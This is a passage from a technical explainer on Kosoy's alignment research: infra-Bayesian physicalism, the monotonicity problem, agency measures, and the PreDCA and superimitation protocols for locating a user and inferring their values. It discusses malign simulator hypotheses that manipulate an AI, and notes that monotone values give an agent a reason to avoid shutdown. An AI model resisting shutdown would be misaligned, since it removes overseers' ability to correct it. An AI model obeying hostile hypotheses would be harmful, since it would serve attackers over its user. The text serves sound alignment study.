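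Confidence thresholds do not protect against a hypothesis that attacks through the physical side effects of computing it, such as heat or electrical signals, rather than through the AI's choices. The best solution Kosoy knows is homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

Even for attacks through the AI's choices, the number of questions depends on the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. The commenter who devised the example of $N$ decisions thought this ratio could well be $2^{100}$ or more, which would make the number of questions absurdly large. Kosoy first argued that a ratio that large would mean we are almost certainly already living in a hostile simulation, making AI risk a minor problem by comparison, but she later withdrew this argument.

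Her mistake concerned bridge rules, which specify where in the universe the AI's observations come from. A hypothesis must include these as well as the laws of physics, and they can take many bits. Simulators would choose to imitate an AI that is about to make an important decision, so a hypothesis about them can leave out much of this information. It can therefore be shorter than the true hypothesis even if no simulators exist.

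Kosoy proposed a prior that gives every hypothesis a large penalty-free allowance for bridge rules. She thought one could prove that two agents with this prior, in the same universe and with similar information, would reach similar beliefs. She later included this idea as a conjecture in her physicalist framework. The commenter doubted that anyone could write down a prior that an attacker could not exploit. PreDCA, her next protocol, instead tries to recognise and discard hostile hypotheses.

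## Why model the user as a computation running in the world?

A designer gives the delegative agents a channel marked "advisor", and they treat whatever arrives on it as the advisor's choice, so they never have to find their user. Their theorems also assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the whole world, including the advisor. Kosoy's later protocols are meant to work without either assumption. This requires a different kind of hypothesis, which describes a universe containing both the user and the AI.

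### A channel is not a person

Suppose a designer attaches sensors to the user's muscles and feeds the signals to the AI. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks whether the AI will then learn a pointer to the muscles or to the sensors. While the sensors work, both readings predict the same signals, so no number of delegations can distinguish them. But if a sensor sticks on the signal for "make tea", an agent that serves the person should ignore the signal. An agent that serves the sensor will conclude that its user wants only tea and keep making it, even after the person has left.

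DIRL's guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers only avoidable corruption and a sensor may wear out no matter what anyone does. Better sensors don't help much either, because someone still has to decide where to draw the boundary around the person. Kosoy's candidates include the retina and the muscles, the physical boundary of the brain, and the boundary of the cortex. She also asks whether a person's inner monologue counts as input and output.

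The difficulty comes from the form of the agent's hypotheses. Each one relates the agent's outputs to its inputs and leaves the agent outside the world. Kosoy calls this arrangement Cartesian. The laws of physics don't include the agent's camera, so such a hypothesis also needs a bridge rule that connects the physical world to what the agent observes.

In the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy describes a symptom of this to the host, Daniel Filan. Suppose someone throws a towel over the AI's camera and every pixel goes black. That event is very simple in terms of the agent's inputs, so the hypothesis "physics as usual until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes" is barely more complex than "physics as usual". So a Cartesian agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it, because nothing in physics gives that camera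 a special role.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Alexander Appel consider the obvious objection that a bridge rule may take only about a thousand bits, which a predictor that favours simple hypotheses would learn after a similar number of mistakes. They answer that an agent that has to act can make far more mistakes than a predictor. If it gets a reward only after entering the right 30-bit password, it may need about a billion attempts. The extra bits also increase the advantage of a hostile hypothesis that can do without them. If it avoids 500 of them, any practical threshold for discarding hypotheses would discard the true one.

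### When none of the hypotheses is true

The assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true is hard to meet in any complicated world, and harder still if the world contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes. The AI faces a similar problem when the user thinks about what the AI will do next. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls an environment non-realizable if the agent does not or cannot consider it possible at the start.

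A Bayesian agent in such an environment can be wrong even about things it has good evidence on. For example, the agent might have two hypotheses. Under the tea hypothesis, the user chooses tea on 60% of days and it rains on 50% of days. Under the coffee hypothesis, the user chooses tea on 40% of days and it rains on 70%. In fact, the user chooses tea on 60% of days and it rains on 80%.

The tea hypothesis is exactly right about the user, but the coffee hypothesis is closer to the truth about the weather, and the evidence from the weather outweighs the evidence from the drinks. After a thousand days the total evidence typically favours the coffee hypothesis by a factor of around $10^{37}$, so the agent is practically certain that its user prefers coffee. Kosoy makes the same point to Filan with a sequence of bits, where an agent fails to learn a regular pattern in the even bits because the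 odd bits fit none of its hypotheses.

Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis to leave out the weather, because each hypothesis can be a set of distributions. The set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The tea hypothesis becomes the set of all distributions in which the user chooses tea on 60% of days, whatever the weather. Rain is then not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

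The agent then takes the action whose worst expected reward over the set $C$ is highest:

$$\max_{a}\;\min_{p\in C}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}[r(a)]$$

For example, the agent may know only that the chance of rain lies between 30% and 80%. It can sow a crop that yields 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, or water a smaller plot by hand, which yields 0.4 either way.

| Action | Reward if the chance of rain is 30% | Reward if it is 80% | Worst case |
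|---|---|---|---|
| Sow the crop | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Water by hand | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent waters by hand. A Bayesian who gave the two extremes equal weight would expect 0.55 from sowing, and would sow.

Filan asked Kosoy what one would lose by averaging over the set like this. She replied that any average gives an ordinary Bayesian agent, whose guarantees hold only if the world matches something in its prior. If the true chance of rain is 35%, the Bayesian gets 0.35 on average, not 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent gets at least its worst-case value, wherever in the set the truth lies.

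The rule is less timid than it looks because it applies only within a hypothesis, so the agent stays pessimistic only about what it can't learn. The agent has a prior over many such sets and learns which of them fit its observations. If it finds that the chance of rain is always at least 60%, the worst case for sowing rises to 0.6, and the agent sows.

### Which programs does the universe run?

Kosoy and Appel use these sets to model the agent as part of the world. Their framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is now called formal computational realism. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of programs. A program's output is a mathematical fact, but an agent can be unsure of it because it can't run every program.

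$\Gamma$ is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs, and $\Phi$ is the set of physical states. A hypothesis is a convex set of distributions over $\Gamma\times\Phi$. Hypotheses may use different physical states, such as particles in one and fields in another, but $\Gamma$ is the same in all of them.

Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical state would have been different had the program's output been different. The formal test, which Kosoy and Appel call the bridge transform, gives a set $\alpha$ of output assignments physically indistinguishable from the true one. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the physical world determines that output, so the program is running.

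Suppose a universe consists of one lamp, and there are two programs, P and Q, that each output 0 or 1. The lamp is on exactly when P outputs 1. The agent does not know what either program outputs.

| Output of P | Output of Q | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | on |

If the lamp is on, $\alpha$ can contain the last two rows. P outputs 1 in both, so P is running. Q outputs 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the lamp can be on without anyone having computed Q.

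The test can also give a graded answer. For example, suppose a faulty lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a single program outputs 1 and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. Both cases give at least a 0.2 chance of light and a 0.1 chance of darkness, so they overlap by 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running is at most this overlap, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7.

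The test needs infra-Bayesian ignorance about the outputs. If the agent's hypothesis fixed Q's output at 0, only the row with outputs 1 and 0 would be compatible with the lit lamp, and Q would count as running even though the lamp doesn't depend on it. For hypotheses that are single probability distributions, the bridge transform counts more or less every program as running all the time.

This raises the question of whether a program's running is an objective fact or depends on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the two may coincide, because an agent that has learned Q's output is itself part of the physical world, which then contains a record of that output. They have no theorem showing this, but they want one, partly because an AI that shares its user's goals must also agree with the user about which computations are happening.

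### Finding an agent in the universe

A physicalist agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the hypothetical universe where that code is running, so it doesn't need a bridge rule. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there. A universe may contain one copy of the agent, several, or none, and a universe with none hardly affects the agent's choices. Theories that explain the agent's existence therefore gain influence, much as evolution gains support from explaining why people exist. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted and can't reason this way.

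The same search can in principle find the user. If the user is a program, the muscles and sensors are only physical things that carry its output, and the program keeps running when a sensor jams. The AI still has to work out which programs are agents and which agent is the user, and PreDCA adds steps for both.

Modelling the user as a program also lets us express the AI's and the user's values in the same terms. Kosoy and Appel define an agent's losses, the opposite of rewards, over which programs run and what they output. For example, an agent that wants diamonds cares about programs that simulate the physics used to define diamond. People and AIs sense and act differently, so a reward function defined on one's inputs can't be applied directly to the other's, but both can have values about the same programs. Kosoy and Appel think human preferences are fairly similar to wanting diamonds,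 with a "theory of people" implicit in the brain in place of the physics.

They prove that translating an ordinary Cartesian hypothesis into a physicalist one leaves every policy's loss unchanged, provided that the agent's computer can't simulate the agent itself in situations that never happen. They argue, but do not prove, that hostile hypotheses lose most of their advantage, since the true hypothesis no longer needs the added complexity of a bridge rule. An agent that acts only when its remaining hypotheses agree, as the delegative agents do, might then ask few enough questions to be practical.

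### Programs an agent could not object to

For several years, the framework's bridge transform could establish that a program was running but never that it wasn't. In the lamp universe, a closer look might reveal some tiny feature that depends on Q, so the possibilities always included some in which Q runs.

Suppose that Q simulates a person in agony, and that the agent's loss is 1 if Q runs and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can leave the lamp universe as it is, or add a machine that runs Q. If it adds the machine, the loss is 1. If it doesn't, Q may or may not be running, and since the agent plans for the worst case, it counts the loss as 1 there too. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two options, even though its loss function penalizes running Q.

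Kosoy and Appel therefore adopted the monotonicity principle, which requires that an agent's loss never increase when more programs run, other things being equal. Their simplest illustration is a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. Having neither experience must be the worst outcome for this agent and having both the best, so being in the red room can't be worse than not existing, however much the agent dislikes red.

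More generally, the destruction of everything the agent cares about is always the worst outcome, and creating another, disconnected world can never do harm. A selfish agent must therefore rank its own death as the worst outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to avoid being shut down. People don't think like this, and can easily imagine worlds worse than nothing.

Kosoy and Appel offered several responses without settling on one. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution never required them to be. The formalism may be wrong. An agent can never be certain that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to some other fate might be betting on what comes after. Or perhaps we should accept the principle.

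They also argued that an AI that followed the monotone version of a user's values would usually do nearly what the user wanted. It would choose wrongly between annihilation and something worse, but it would face only those options if something had already gone badly wrong. A footnote gives a more troubling case, in which an AI seeks a compromise between several users by making a separate world for each. Alice's world might include atrocities against a copy of Bob, and the AI would not count them against the plan.

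In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy called monotonicity "by far the biggest issue with the framework" and announced a proposed solution, which she had sketched in a short note. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* followed in April 2025. Any repair has to let an agent conclude that a program is not running. Kosoy and Appel had rejected the obvious way to do this, which is to keep only the largest sets $\alpha$ the bridge transform allows. In the lamp universe, that would mean Q definitely isn't running. But a more detailed description of the same universe could then contradict a coarser one, when it should only add information. They expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.

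Kosoy calls the new solution "seemingly satisfactory". If it holds up, an AI can be a physicalist and still serve a user who thinks some computations should never happen.

### How much an ideal agent tells us about a real one

In February 2023 a mathematics graduate who had studied infra-Bayesianism for more than three months under Kosoy's mentorship published a long, mostly critical assessment of it. The graduate mainly doubted whether a theory of ideal agents would help with the first dangerous AI systems.

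The critic accepts that ideals can be informative. Nobody can predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov will play by studying his neurons, but he plays roughly like a perfect player. Since a perfect player provably never falls for the scholar's mate, a four-move checkmate, we can expect that Kasparov won't either. But the critic thinks the first AIs able to defeat humanity will be much further from any ideal. They might be about as capable as Napoleon and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller combined, and also able to copy themselves. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind in response to evidence, but knowing how Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents differ would not have helped British generals predict him.

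Kosoy agrees that real agents will at best approximate infra-Bayesian ones, but still expects the theory to give useful insights into them. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she compares it to thermodynamics, because concepts like heat, work and entropy help people design better engines even if they never do a calculation. She also finds it plausible that deep learning already approximates an ideal learner with a bias towards simple hypotheses.

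The comparison with engines is good but limited, because every engine obeys the laws of thermodynamics, however badly built, while trained neural networks may not obey the laws of ideal agency closely enough for the concepts to be useful. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the programme's theorems don't bear on it. The critic also expects opaque training methods to produce a transformative AI before anyone can design one on principles they understand. Kosoy is fairly optimistic that her programme leads to a solution, but finds it much harder to say whether the solution will come in time.

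A commenter on the assessment criticized the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it foresees that the player will take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. Infra-Bayesian agents do take only that box, but this result depends on Nirvana, the imaginary reward state that also appears in DLRL. The commenter thought that this hard-codes the answer.

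Kosoy replied that a newer version of the mathematics removes Nirvana, and that the important test is whether an agent can learn to do well. Ordinary reinforcement learners fail to reach the best reward in some repeated games against predictors. An infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it, as long as the game doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. The commenter still expected a good learner to do well in games that do depend on such situations, but Kosoy suspected that this is impossible.

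### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

The critic also complained that the theory had surprisingly few results behind its imposing formulas, but granted that only two people had worked on it for a few years. There are more results now, including Kosoy's analysis of an infra-Bayesian version of linear bandits, which are problems where the agent repeatedly picks an action and gets a reward, and the action has no lasting effect.

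*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats a much broader class of problems. Its models assign each action a set of distributions over outcomes, and it bounds the agent's regret by a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient:

$$\min_{p}\;\max_{\mu}\left\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max f^{M}-f^{\overline{M}}(a)\big]\;\middle|\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_H^2(\overline{M}(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\right\}$$

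Here $\overline{M}$ is the agent's current estimate of the world, and $f^{M}(a)$ is the value of action $a$ if model $M$ is true. The agent chooses $p$, a probability distribution over actions. An imagined opponent then chooses $\mu$, a probability distribution over rival models, to make the agent's loss as large as possible. The opponent must keep the average distance $D_H^2$ between the predictions of the rival models and those of the estimate below $\varepsilon^2$. If the coefficient is small, the agent can act so that any model under which it would lose a lot also predicts observations noticeably different from those the estimate predicts. The agent then either does well or finds out that its estimate is wrong.

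The coefficient is "fuzzy" because the limit applies to the average distance. Suppose $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01 and the agent would lose 0.4 under a rival model at a distance of 0.02. An older version of the coefficient excludes this rival because it is too far away. In the fuzzy version, the opponent can give it half the weight, so it contributes a loss of 0.2.

Kosoy describes coefficients of this kind as a nearly universal theory of regret bounds for episodic reinforcement learning, the setting that delegation was meant to go beyond. The new results don't require a true hypothesis, but they don't provide a way to avoid permanent mistakes. An AI that has to find its user in the real world faces both problems. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved a regret bound for physicalist agents when they introduced them.

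## How does precursor detection find the user and their values?

In PreDCA, the AI looks for its user inside each of its hypotheses about the universe. It lists the agents that could have prevented it from existing, works out which of them is the user and what that user wants, and chooses a policy accordingly. The user needs no special channel for giving rewards or orders, so neither the AI nor anyone else can corrupt one.

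Kosoy built PreDCA from two tools. The bridge transform, from *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, determines which programs a hypothetical universe is running. An agency measure scores how much a program behaves like an agent with a goal and indicates what that goal is. She first described PreDCA in an informal note and a talk, then published a revised version, superimitation, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

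### The agents that came before

Let G be the AI's program, and let H be another agent that exists according to some hypothesis. H is a precursor of G if H could have followed a policy under which G would never have run. Suppose a programmer switches on an AI, and nobody would have run its code if she hadn't. She is a precursor, and so are an electrician who could have cut the power and a distant civilisation that could have invaded Earth in the Bronze Age.

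Precursor detection excludes agents whose existence depends on the AI's choices. When the AI works out which programs are running, it assumes nothing about its own policy, so a robot that it may or may not build later doesn't count as running. The AI therefore can't mistake a robot it builds for its creator.

The words "could have" create a technical problem. To evaluate what would happen if H followed some policy, an infra-Bayesian agent keeps only the possibilities in the hypothesis in which H follows it. This works for the agent's own future actions, which the hypothesis leaves open. But a hypothesis in which the programmer certainly switches the AI on contains no possibilities in which she doesn't, so the test gives no answer about the person it is supposed to find.

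To repair this, Kosoy also applies the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis, provided they are not much more complex to describe. One such version might specify only that the programmer spends the morning somehow, which includes staying in bed and never running the AI. Kosoy also suspects that the problem may be rare. If the programmer launches the AI only because she predicts it will behave well, the launch depends on the AI's policy, and the hypothesis already leaves that policy open.

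Kosoy later suggested a neater definition that applies the bridge transform twice. In the universe with a single lamp, program P counts as running because the lamp depends on its output. The new definition first determines whether the AI's program runs, then treats that fact like the lamp and looks for the programs it depends on. Here the programmer's decision takes the place of P. There are two natural ways to get from the first step to the second, and she wasn't sure which is correct.

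### Sorting the precursors

Most precursors have nothing to do with what the AI should want, and some may be hostile. Kosoy proposes sorting them with a rough classifier. It should label humans "benign", and it should label as "irrelevant" any non-human agents in the AI's real history, such as animals and earlier AIs. In most hypotheses where someone simulates the AI for their own purposes, it should label at least one precursor "malign". The AI discards every hypothesis that contains a malign precursor.

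Hostile simulators can't easily avoid being listed as precursors. The AI inside their simulation would not exist if they had not run it, so they meet the definition.

This defence differs from delegation because the AI checks precursors before it plans. A delegative agent keeps the hostile hypothesis and relies on its advisor at the critical moment, whereas a PreDCA agent has already discarded that hypothesis, so it never affects an action, however accurate its predictions are.

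Kosoy thinks the same step protects against some attacks through the physical side effects of a computation. If such an attack requires the AI to run a dangerous program on an outside computer, the AI would have a reason to run it only under a hostile hypothesis.

If the classifier labels a simulator irrelevant, the hostile hypothesis keeps its weight. It could also label chimpanzees or an old chess program malign, and the AI would then discard the true hypothesis, because the real history contains both. Kosoy suggests using each agent's intelligence and computing resources as evidence, along with a very rough model of the human brain and whatever people know about other AIs. Simulators who can generate everything an AI observes presumably have far more computing power than a human brain. But she had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which requires knowledge from outside computer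 science.

### Picking out one person

Even a perfect classifier would leave a great many humans as candidates, most of them long dead. In Kosoy's first sketch, the AI followed a combination of all their goals. She then added a way to select the user, based on how closely each agent's actions and observations are linked to the AI's.

We can measure how much one agent affects another by supposing that the first takes a random action and calculating how much information the second agent's later observations carry about that action. If the AI prints one of 64 characters at random, someone reading the screen receives all 6 bits, while someone in the next building receives practically none.

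The user should be the agent for whom the round trip of influence, from the AI to the agent and back, takes the least time. A person in the same room can read the AI's screen and react in front of its camera within seconds. A colleague who has to answer a message takes minutes. An agent ten light-years away would need at least twenty years. If the AI allows ten seconds for the round trip, only the person in the room qualifies.

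Information flows less completely from the user to the AI, because a camera doesn't pick up every signal from the user's brain. Kosoy therefore suggests fixing a time short enough that only the user should qualify, and having the AI choose the agent for whom the loop carries the most information. At this stage she also kept the malign label, because clever simulators might make one of themselves the nearest agent.

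### Scoring a program as an agent

Once the AI has found the user, it has to work out what the user wants. Any behaviour perfectly achieves the goal of behaving in exactly that way. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued for this reason that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's goals. Kosoy disagrees, and her agency measure subtracts a penalty for goals that are complicated to state.

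The version she used in PreDCA starts from how hard it is to do as well as the agent by luck:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[U(\pi)\ge U(\pi_G)\big]$$

$U$ is a candidate utility function, which assigns a value to outcomes. $\pi_G$ is the policy that program G follows, and $U(\pi)$ is the value that would result if policy $\pi$ replaced it. $\pi$ is drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$. If one random policy in 1,024 would do as well as G, then $g$ is 10 bits.

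The AI then subtracts $K(U)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$. The probability that the agent has goal $U$ is proportional to $2^{\,g(G\mid U)-K(U)}$, so each additional bit of score doubles it.

For example, suppose that a gardener's complete policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. That includes everything the gardener does, such as humming and walking clockwise around the pond. The AI considers three possible goals:

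| Candidate goal | Bits needed to match the gardener's performance | Bits needed to state the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large harvest | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| A tidy garden | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| Acting exactly as this gardener acts | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0 |

A policy can match the harvest without the humming, so 400 bits are enough. To match the gardener on the third goal, a policy has to copy every detail, but the goal contains the same details, so the penalty cancels the score. If a fourth goal, such as a large harvest except on Tuesdays, scored 340, the AI would consider it about a thousand times less likely than the plain harvest.

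This works only if $\xi$ gives more weight to policies with short programs. If every sequence of actions were equally likely and the gardener made 5,000 yes-or-no decisions, a random policy would match all of them with probability $2^{-5000}$. The third goal would then score about 4,000 instead of zero and could easily outscore the harvest goal.

### The measure in its later form

The 2023 version attributes beliefs to the agent as well as a goal:

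$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left(\;\min_{\pi':\;\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi'}[U]\,\ge\,\mathbb{E}_{\zeta_M\pi}[U]}K(\pi')\;-\;K(U,M)\right)$$

$M$ is a universal Turing machine, which one can think of as a programming language. Each language has its own prior, $\zeta_M$, which makes worlds with short descriptions in that language more likely. The minimum is the length of the shortest program for any policy that does at least as well as $\pi$ at achieving the goal $U$, given the beliefs $\zeta_M$. $K(U,M)$ is the length of the shortest description of the goal and the beliefs together. The score is the highest value for any pair of goal and beliefs.

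Including beliefs matters because odd behaviour may come from odd beliefs. A gardener who waters in the rain may want dead plants, or may want a harvest and expect a drought. The measure favours whichever explanation has the shorter description relative to the performance it accounts for.

Kosoy lists a few easily checked properties of the score. AIXI, the ideal agent that no finite program can implement, has an infinite score. A policy that a program can implement scores at most about the length of its shortest program, so a thermostat with a 30-bit rule scores no more than about 30. Changing the language used to measure complexity changes the score by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter's earlier measure of intelligence lacks this stability and also requires fixing the goal in advance.

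Kosoy reads the score as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. On that reading, about 350 of the gardener's 1,000 bits do. If someone used 1,000 coin tosses to decide what a policy does in each situation, the policy would also take about 1,000 bits to describe, but probably none of those bits would serve a goal. More generally, she conjectures, but hasn't proved, that the average score of the policies a program generates from coin tosses is at most about the program's length.

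The 2023 measure is closely related to the one in PreDCA. If $\xi$ favours short programs, a 400-bit policy has probability of about $2^{-400}$. If that policy matches the agent, the chance of matching the agent is at least that high, so the PreDCA measure can't exceed the 2023 measure by more than a constant. Whether the two always agree up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers the 2023 measure because she can show that there are policies of every size in which nearly all the bits contribute to agency, and she can't show this for the PreDCA measure.

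Both versions ignore how long a program takes to run. In the comments under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the unbounded measure a toy model and says a realistic one would have to account for computing time. She also concedes there that her conjecture about when a perfect agent's policy determines its goal is false as stated.

### Finding the program behind the behaviour

The AI has to infer the user's program from the user's actions, which infinitely many programs could have produced. PreDCA selects the program with the highest agency score. That program also specifies what the user would do in situations that never arise, so the AI gets a complete policy from a limited record of actions.

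This also gives a tentative answer to where a person's inputs and outputs begin. In Kosoy's model, an agent can run computations on a sort of internal computer and read the results, and its policy includes what it chooses to compute as well as its outward actions. So two people who behave alike but think differently can have different goals. She speculates that the measure would treat some of a person's mental life as input and output of this kind.

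Such an agent can exist in a universe only if that universe runs the computations in the agent's history. Kosoy considers this condition necessary but possibly not sufficient, since the universe could run those computations without their causing what the agent observed.

### From several goals to one policy

After discarding the malign hypotheses, the AI still has many left, and these may differ on what the user wants. PreDCA combines the goals of the benign precursors within each hypothesis, if there are several, and then combines the results across hypotheses.

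Utility functions have no common unit. If one runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 1,000, adding them would let the second dominate. Kosoy proposes to put them on a common scale, though she doesn't say how, or to hold a vote. In the vote, each hypothesis has a weight proportional to its prior probability, and the outcome is a "maximal lottery", a way of choosing a policy at random such that no other policy would, on average, beat the chosen one in a head-to-head vote.

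The AI cannot gain by altering the people it serves, because it counts only their goals as they were before it could influence them.

### Superimitation

The 2023 version presents the same idea as a relationship between two agents, an original and an imitator. The imitator receives the original's policy and pursues the original's goals significantly better than the original does. Kosoy contrasts this with inverse reinforcement learning, which usually aims to do as well as the person, or better only by removing noise.

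Even when the AI knows the original's policy, improving on it can be hard. The AI can presumably infer the original's goal exactly only if the original pursues it perfectly, which leaves nothing to improve. If the original makes mistakes, the AI could do better, but its estimate of the goal will also be off, and that error may cancel the gain.

So the imitator needs some advantage. One option is to give it more sensors or more ways to act. Kosoy finds this disappointing as the only advantage, because she wants the AI to think better than a person as well as sense and do more. She prefers to give the imitator faster hardware, so that it can run computations that the original can't. Suppose a chemist can compare a thousand candidate drugs and the AI can compare a billion. The AI can then find a better drug while judging it by the chemist's own standard.

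*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an agent detector to find the original. This mathematical operation would take a hypothesis about the universe and return all the agents in it. The bridge transform would identify which programs run, and the agency measure would pick out those that count as agents.

### A room with one person in it

The detector would return animals, other AIs and possibly aliens as well as the user. To pick out the user, the 2023 version relies on how the designers set up the AI's first moments rather than on a classifier.

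The AI starts in a room with the user, who can read everything it writes on a terminal. The AI can watch much of what the user does through a camera. This creates a short causal loop between them that the AI doesn't have with any other agent in its early history. The designers would have to make sure that no other agents are in the room and that the threshold for counting as an agent is high enough. Otherwise, the AI could mistake an insect for the user.

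The same causal analysis can also identify when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI then imitates the user only as they were up to that moment. Suppose the user wants a cure for a disease, and research has a 60% chance of finding one. The AI could also drug the user into perfect contentment without a cure. If the AI served whatever the user wants afterwards, drugging would score 1 and research 0.6. Under the user's earlier goal, drugging scores 0, so the AI does the research.

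The cut-off doesn't limit the AI to what the user has already done, because the user's earlier program also covers situations they have never faced. Several equivalent programs may fit the same past, and Kosoy would probably choose among them by length.

### How the AI chooses

In its simplest form, the full specification is short. For every hypothesis in its prior, the AI does the following:

1. It finds all the agents.
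2. It picks out the user by the causal loop.
3. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
4. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function.

The AI then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses. For each hypothesis, it uses the utility function of the user it found under that hypothesis.

For example, suppose the AI has four hypotheses and is choosing between plans X, Y and Z. The last three columns give each plan's value to the user, if there is exactly one user.

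| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Users found | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants a quiet garden | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The user wants a large harvest | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Two people are equally close to the AI | 0.04 | 2 | – | – | – |
| A simulation with nobody in the room | 0.90 | 0 | – | – | – |

Plan Z serves the simulators, who promise a reward of 1 for it. An ordinary reinforcement learner that sees its reward as an observation would choose Z because it considers the simulation 90% likely. The superimitating AI discards the last two hypotheses. Plan X then scores $0.05\times0.9+0.01\times0.1=0.046$ and plan Y scores 0.039, so the AI chooses X.

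This version doesn't let possible users trade with one another, even though a user in one hypothesis may think another hypothesis fairly likely and care about what the AI does there. Kosoy therefore adds two optional steps, in which the AI infers each possible user's prior and then conducts Nash bargaining among the possible users, each judging by their own beliefs and goals. Without an agreement, the AI would follow the policy it had already selected. The Nash bargaining solution is the option that maximises the product of everyone's gains over that policy.

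Suppose one possible user gets 0.5 under that policy and another gets 0.3. One compromise would give them 0.7 and 0.4, and another would give both 0.6. The products of the gains are $0.2\times0.1=0.02$ and $0.1\times0.3=0.03$, so the AI chooses the second compromise.

### Simulations that include the user

The simulation in the table was easy to discard because it had no user. More careful simulators would include one, and the simplest version of superimitation has no malign label to identify them. For such cases, Kosoy relies on her conjecture that physicalist agents in the same universe, with similar priors and evidence, reach similar beliefs.

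She argues for it by comparing two kinds of agents. If the AI is much more influential than its user, simulators have more reason to fake the AI's experiences than the user's. If both are Cartesian agents, the AI will then assign a much higher probability to being in a simulation than the user will. Its beliefs will diverge from the user's, and it may act on a hypothesis that the user would never accept.

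For physicalist agents, a simulation that fakes the AI's observations in enough detail must also compute the user, because the AI watches the user closely. The user's program then runs inside the simulation too, so a user who reasons as a physicalist should consider the simulation about as likely as the AI does. Under the simulation hypothesis, the user is still the nearest agent, so the AI still works for them.

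Simulators might fool the AI with a crude copy of the user, one the user wouldn't recognise as themselves. Kosoy doubts that this could work indefinitely, but says that if necessary the agent detector could accept crude copies as users. The argument also assumes that people reason at least roughly like physicalist agents, which she considers unclear.

The AI's prior may also differ from the user's. In a world with traps, the AI might act on this difference before the evidence removes it. Kosoy thinks this need not be critical, but that if it is, the AI might have to rely more on the prior it infers from the user.

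### What is formal so far

The bridge transform has a definition and theorems, and the agency measure has a definition and a few simple properties. But *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives no complete mathematical statement of the agent detector, the rule for identifying the user or the agreement conjecture, so nobody can yet prove that the whole protocol is aligned.

Kosoy says such a proof should show that the AI does approximately as well as possible, judged by the user's own beliefs, which is the standard in DIRL's first corollary. The AI may still do better than the user could, because it can start from the same beliefs and gather more evidence.

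Kosoy also hasn't decided what kind of agent the user is in the model. If people are physicalist agents, the user and the AI can share one framework. If they are Cartesian agents, the AI would have to either treat the user's viewpoint as privileged, using mathematics that is at a very early stage, or translate the user's goals into physicalist ones. Modelling people as physicalist agents used to require them to accept the monotonicity principle, but Kosoy now thinks it doesn't.

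She expects the protocol to pass through three stages: an informal model, a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, and a model that someone could conceivably build. In 2023 she placed it in the first stage.

Later work, up to April 2026, deals mostly with foundations. Kosoy has published lectures on the theory and a variant of online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once. Others have worked on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents, on the running time of a class of abstract machines, and on interpreting quantum mechanics with the physicalist framework. The 2025 repair of the monotonicity problem bears most directly on superimitation, but none of these publications is a formal model of the protocol. This order follows Kosoy's plan, in which superimitation is at best a second priority until the general theory of agents is much more advanced.

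## Does precursor detection still need an advisor?

In Kosoy's early protocols, delegation revealed what the user wanted and showed the agent which actions were safe. PreDCA and superimitation don't need delegation to learn the user's goal, because the AI infers it from the user's program.

Neither protocol uses delegation for the second job either. In both PreDCA as Kosoy first described it and the 2023 specification in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the AI only observes the user and works for them, and never lets a person act in its place. The nearest thing to delegation is Kosoy's remark that PreDCA can be combined with the Hippocratic principle to avoid catastrophic mistakes the AI might make out of ignorance, but she didn't explain how. The 2023 overview mentions the principle once, as a weak form of corrigibility that might be feasible, and doesn't make it part of superimitation.

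### What an AI with the right values can still get wrong

An AI can know exactly what its user wants and still not know which actions would make that impossible to achieve. In the two-world example, the AI may know that the user wants the good state but not which of the two actions leads there. If its prior is wrong about a trap, it may discover the error only after falling into the trap.

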